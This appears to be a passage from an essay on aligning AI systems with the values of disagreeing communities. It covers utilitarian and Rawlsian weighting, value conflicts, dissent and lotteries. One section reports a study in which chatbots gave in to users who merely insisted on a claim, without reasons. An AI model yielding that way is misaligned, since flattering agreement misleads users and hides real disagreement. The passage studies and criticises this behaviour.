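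Popularity does not prove that a design is right either. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that studying what people do or believe is not enough to work out what ought to happen, because people can be mistaken. According to Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, records of choices also look the same whether someone picked an answer out of deep conviction, on a whim or through a misunderstanding.

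### Preferences, interests and rights

A system frustrates a preference when someone gets something other than what they wanted, as when a music service plays a hit to a listener who hoped for something obscure. It sets back an interest when it makes someone's life go worse, whether or not they notice. For example, exhaust from traffic rerouted by a navigation app can harm a child who sleeps beside the road, even if the child has no opinion about the app. Violating a right differs from both. If a hospital gives a software company identifiable medical records after the patients refused, it violates their right to privacy, even if nobody misuses the data and the resulting model improves their care.

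Some unmet preferences deserve little weight. *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes that the preferences people express can be prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating. If a user wants a site to hide every post by a gay couple, the site hardly wrongs that user by ignoring the preference.

Rights, by contrast, limit what other people's gains can justify. Gabriel describes them as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that resist aggregation. If patients have a right to refuse, the hospital can't override it by showing that the total benefit to others outweighs the harm to those patients. Rights don't settle every dispute, because both sides may claim one. In the comment-filter example, Community A might claim a right not to face abuse, and Community B a right to speak in its own way.

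### Total welfare and the worst off

Utilitarians judge a design by the total wellbeing of everyone it affects. A gain counts the same whoever receives it, so a designer can't give less weight to members of a small or unpopular community, or ignore people who never use the system. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the people affected would expect to do best under this rule.

However, the total doesn't depend on who bears the losses. Suppose a stricter filter spares each of a million readers a moment's irritation, worth 0.001, but 1,000 members of B lose 0.9 each because they no longer have the one place where they could talk freely. The readers gain 1,000 in total and B loses 900, so the change counts as an improvement. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) argues that utilitarian thinking dominates research on AI fairness, and repeats the old criticism that such thinking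 can neglect the intrinsic value of individuals. Even if 0.9 understates what B loses, as a utilitarian could reply, the total would still favour the change if there were enough mildly irritated readers.

Gabriel adds that utilitarianism may be easier to build into a machine than respect for rights, because it resembles reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. This may lead engineers to favour utilitarianism, but it isn't evidence that utilitarianism is correct.

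A rival view gives priority to whoever is worst off. Its best-known source is the philosopher John Rawls, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* applies his principles to AI. Once everyone has equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, Rawls allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. He argues for this with a thought experiment called the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Since any of them might turn out to belong to B, none has reason to choose rules that favor A.

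Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the veil of ignorance in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who didn't know their own position were more likely than those who did to choose principles that prioritise the worst off, and more likely to endorse their choice on reflection. Greater concern for fairness explained the pattern better than politics or attitudes to risk. This makes it less likely that people behind the veil are merely being cautious. The studies are evidence of which principles people accept, but they don't show that those principles are right.

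Applied strictly, the rule lets a tiny gain for the worst-off group outweigh a large loss for everybody else, as long as nobody else ends up below that group. Most people would object to taking 0.3 from A to give B 0.01. A softer version gives extra weight to those who have less but still counts everyone else. For example, averaging the square roots of people's scores makes a gain count for more when it goes to someone with a low score. In the original comment-filter example, the strict setting would then get about 0.85 and the lenient one 0.81, so the majority's preferred setting would still win. A formula that gave enough extra weight to low scores would reverse the result. A company's promise to give priority to the worst off therefore means little unless the company states how much priority they get.

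### A procedure that people with different values can accept

Gabriel looks for principles that people can accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality, and doubts that the task is to find the true moral theory. Even someone who had found that theory probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building it into a powerful technology would then mean imposing it on people who don't accept it.

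People can support the same principles for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. One person supports human rights because life is sacred, another because they are part of a contract between citizens and the state, and a third because they tend to promote welfare. All three can agree that an AI system shouldn't help anyone commit torture. But rights with wide support, such as protection from violence, mostly rule things out and give designers little guidance about what a system should do. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people agree on them.

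In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that AI should follow principles that result from fair processes. They consider the common goal of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant incomplete, because it gives too little guidance when a system affects several parties and does not require anyone to justify the system to the people it affects. Fair processes would give the losing community a reason to accept a decision even if it never shares the winners' values.

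But somebody has to design the procedure, and people can disagree about that too. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* questions whether any real institution can be completely fair in this sense, because people with more power, expertise or information will have more influence. The history of AI ethics codes supports this worry. Gabriel describes a review of 84 codes that found agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But companies and private industry had written the largest share of the codes, regions including Africa and Central Asia had little representation, and the principles meant different things in different codes.

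It would also be impossible to hold a public assembly about every answer a chatbot gives. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes ways to approximate, with fewer resources, the agreement people would reach by deliberating fairly. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) discusses a related proposal, in which a system anticipates the objections of the people affected, and contrasts it with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's demand for actual discourse with them. The difference matters most for small communities, because a system with little information about B may generate weak objections on B's behalf and then answer them.

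### A floor of standards, with local choice above it

Fair procedures can also produce bad results, which is one reason Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want some standards to be non-negotiable. They argue that an AI system should aim to be competent while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond these requirements, it should adapt to local conventions and to legitimate disagreements, such as how much weight to give the individual or the family.

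Their best argument is that some people suffer under widely held values. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that roughly 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A model that faithfully represented each population's values would endorse hitting children in some countries, even though the children had no say.

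Critics object that the floor is itself a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that it comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each part of it is judged by something other than popularity. For instance, a claim is judged accurate by checking it against the facts, and advice is judged competent by its outcomes.

A more serious problem is that the floor doesn't clearly keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation, although Kazeev and Phan say it does. Equal treatment isn't one of the four standards. Where the law allows it, an accurate and honest assistant could help a landlord let flats only to members of one caste. It would also count as competent, because Kazeev and Phan judge competence by whether it helps users reach their goals. They could add a standard of equal rights, but its content would be one of the contested values that the floor was supposed to avoid.

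The minimum standards also don't settle most conflicts between communities. The strict and lenient comment filters can both be accurate, honest and lawful, so choosing between them requires other criteria.

These positions are compatible. In a later essay, Gabriel argues that AI systems used in certain social contexts must be open to public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, which requires particular attention to the worst off.

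### Values that share no common measure

The calculations so far put all gains and losses on one scale. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure for ranking them. Spizzirri applies this to content moderation, which has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Engineers usually give each a weight and add them up. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights, so engineers couldn't find them even with better data.

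Two things can be comparable even if they lack a common measure. In *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, Sahlgren and Laitinen imagine a technology company that wants to hire an ethicist. Alex is a well-published philosopher, and Connie is a computer scientist with industry experience. Neither seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, one more publication would make Alex the better candidate, and it seems odd that a single paper could settle the matter. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par".

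A single score cannot represent this. If Alex and Connie both score 0.90 and the extra paper raises Alex's score to 0.91, Alex is ahead. An objective that assigns one number to each option makes every option better than, worse than or equal to every other, however different the values behind the numbers.

Some philosophers deny that parity exists and think we are just ignorant of which candidate is better. On another account, some values come in coarse grades, so all the top candidates are exactly equal and the difference between 0.90 and 0.91 is irrelevant. A developer who accepted either account could keep a single scale, but would have to round the scores under the second.

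The usual reply to Berlin is that decisions weigh these values anyway. The website has to choose a filter setting, and any setting will favour some values over others. Spizzirri accepts much of this. Engineers can keep several objectives separate and discard only the options that are worse on every objective, but to act, the system still has to pick one of the remaining options. It can use an implicit weighting, follow an arbitrary rule, or ask a person each time, which is too slow for most uses.

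Both sides can be right, because Berlin's claim is about whether a correct weight exists and the reply is about the choices people make, which may imply a weight without showing that it was justified.

A decision also requires less precision than this dispute suggests. Suppose the website's staff cannot agree on Community A's weight *w*, but everyone thinks it should be between 0.55 and 0.8. The strict setting beats the lenient one only if *w* is above 0.7, so they can't rank these two. Making the strict setting slightly better for A, at 0.91 instead of 0.90, lowers the threshold only to about 0.69, so they still can't rank them, much like the case of Alex's extra paper. But the moderate setting, which gives A 0.8 and B 0.7, beats the lenient one whenever *w* is above 0.5 and the strict one whenever *w* is below 0.83, so it is best at every weight the staff accept. Where no setting is best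 across the whole range, the range still shows that the decision depends on a judgment and not on the data.

### Three responses to a genuine conflict

Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, separates genuine conflicts from superficial ones, which disappear once people specify what they mean. Suppose a court can use an accurate sentencing tool only if its maker may keep the inputs secret. Accuracy and transparency conflict if transparency means that everyone must be able to see the inputs, but they may not if it's enough for some people to see them. Petersen discusses three responses to the conflicts that remain.

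One response is to accept that some conflicts are irresolvable, so that neither option is morally better. This acknowledges the difficulty, but it's hard to tell an irresolvable conflict from one that people have just stopped thinking about. It also leaves open what the court should do. Petersen suggests a democratic process in which the affected parties have a hearing, and thinks a coin toss might sometimes be acceptable.

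Another approach is to rank the values. This works well for a few firm protections, as when Rawls puts basic liberties ahead of economic gains, but it becomes extreme when applied to every value. If privacy always comes before accuracy, the smallest gain in privacy justifies any number of wrong diagnoses. A ranking of values may also implicitly rank communities, since putting free expression above protection from offence favours B in the comment-filter example. Even with a ranking, somebody has to interpret the principles. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to recent findings that in a substantial portion of the data used for preference training, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer.

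The last response is to combine the values by treating them all as means to one thing, such as wellbeing. This always gives an answer in theory, but Petersen argues that in practice the conflict returns as a disagreement about what wellbeing is, or about whether a secret algorithm increases it.

Petersen concludes that accepting irresolvable conflicts is the most realistic policy. That seems right for many disputes between values, but it needs more care when the values belong to different communities. Chang thinks that a person whose options are on a par can create a reason for one of them by committing to it, for instance by choosing philosophy over software development. Sahlgren and Laitinen suggest that groups could do the same when they choose between definitions of algorithmic fairness. But someone who chooses a career has to live with the choice, whereas a majority that commits to the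 strict filter places much of the burden on B. Sahlgren and Laitinen also mention the objection that if fairness itself requires priority for the worst off, there was a reason to favour one option all along, so the options were never on a par.

### Leaving room for dissent

If no formula settles these conflicts, it matters who can object and when. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) discusses a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with arrest photos. The service wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour, which the ACLU considered disproportionate. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommends for such a task. Amazon was judging the system by its specifications, while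 the ACLU was judging it by what might happen to people whom the police misidentify.

Dobbe and colleagues want channels for dissent at three stages:

- **Design.** Before anyone builds the system, the people affected discuss what it may model and who will bear the side effects. If they can't agree, not building it should remain an option.
- **Training.** The team agrees on how to test whether the system meets people's needs and whether it hides biases.
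- **Deployment.** Users can leave without penalty ("exit") or propose changes that the operator takes seriously ("voice").

Starting at the design stage lets people object before the company has spent its money. But the paper doesn't say when an objection should prevail. Giving every group a veto can leave no option, a weakness that the WikiProject method shares. If no group has a veto, the company may listen and go ahead anyway. Even a decision not to build the system has losers, such as a family whose missing child it might have found. Exit also doesn't help people who aren't users, such as someone misidentified by a street camera, who has no account to close.

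### Showing disagreement instead of averaging it away

Some recent work argues that a system should at least make disagreement visible. *Justice After Identity* warns that language models may produce "polished reconciliations where genuine disagreement remains", or resort to abstractions that leave open whose interests must yield. Such answers can make it harder for a community to press its objection, because everyone already appears to agree.

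Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, focus on single conversations. A chatbot that agrees with every user will express many views across its conversations, but each user hears only their own. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to acknowledge the limits of a view, point out when other reasonable views conflict with it, and change position when given reasons, not because the user insists.

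Two models, both since replaced by newer ones, were tested on short conversations in which a user made a claim and then insisted on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81% of 100. Annotators judged that Claude had good reasons for only 18% of its revisions, and GPT-4o for only 11%.

These last figures probably understate how often the models had good reasons for their revisions. Annotators had to count a revision as giving in when its basis was unclear, which lowers the figures, although the paper describes them as upper bounds. A third of the users' claims were also broadly correct, so moving towards the user's view wasn't always a mistake. The study still supports the modest point that a model can express different opinions to different users while challenging few of them.

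Vishwarupe and colleagues also ask who decides what counts as a good reason. If annotators accept a published study but not lived experience or an Indigenous tradition, they will mark some communities' reasons as mere pressure. A system built to show disagreement could then show only the kind its designers recognise.

Visible disagreement is most useful before a decision, when A might learn something about B that changes its mind.

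### Does taking part protect a group that always loses the vote?

Suppose communities A and B make ten decisions together by majority vote, and B, with 20% of the votes, disagrees with A every time. B loses all ten, however fair the discussion and however many of its members attend. Taking part can still help B if A didn't realise how its choices were harming B, which design workshops sometimes reveal, but not if A knows about the harm and still prefers its own way. B's presence may even make things worse by letting A claim that everyone had a say.

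A lottery would let B win some decisions, as following a randomly chosen rater does. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and that some randomness in algorithmic decisions can help. With a 20% chance of winning each decision, B would lose all ten only about 11% of the time. But a claim's strength isn't the same as the number of people who make it. If B has more at stake, its chance should be higher, and someone has to judge how much higher.

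Lotteries suit decisions where either outcome is tolerable, such as whose festival appears on a site's front page, but they protect rights poorly. A group facing wrongful detention needs more than a one-in-five chance of avoiding it, so it needs a rule that the majority can't vote away.

Outvoted people also need some way to challenge decisions that the makers of a general rule didn't foresee. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* proposes to focus less on involving the public in training AI and more on making AI accountable to the people it affects. It compares AI to unelected officials, whose controversial decisions people may have reason to accept if elected bodies oversee the officials and the officials give reasons that people can contest. This is more promising for a permanent minority than another consultation, because B doesn't have to win a vote. But someone must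 have the power to overturn the decision, and appeals that rarely succeed, like those of the Arab users whom Facebook restricted, offer little protection.
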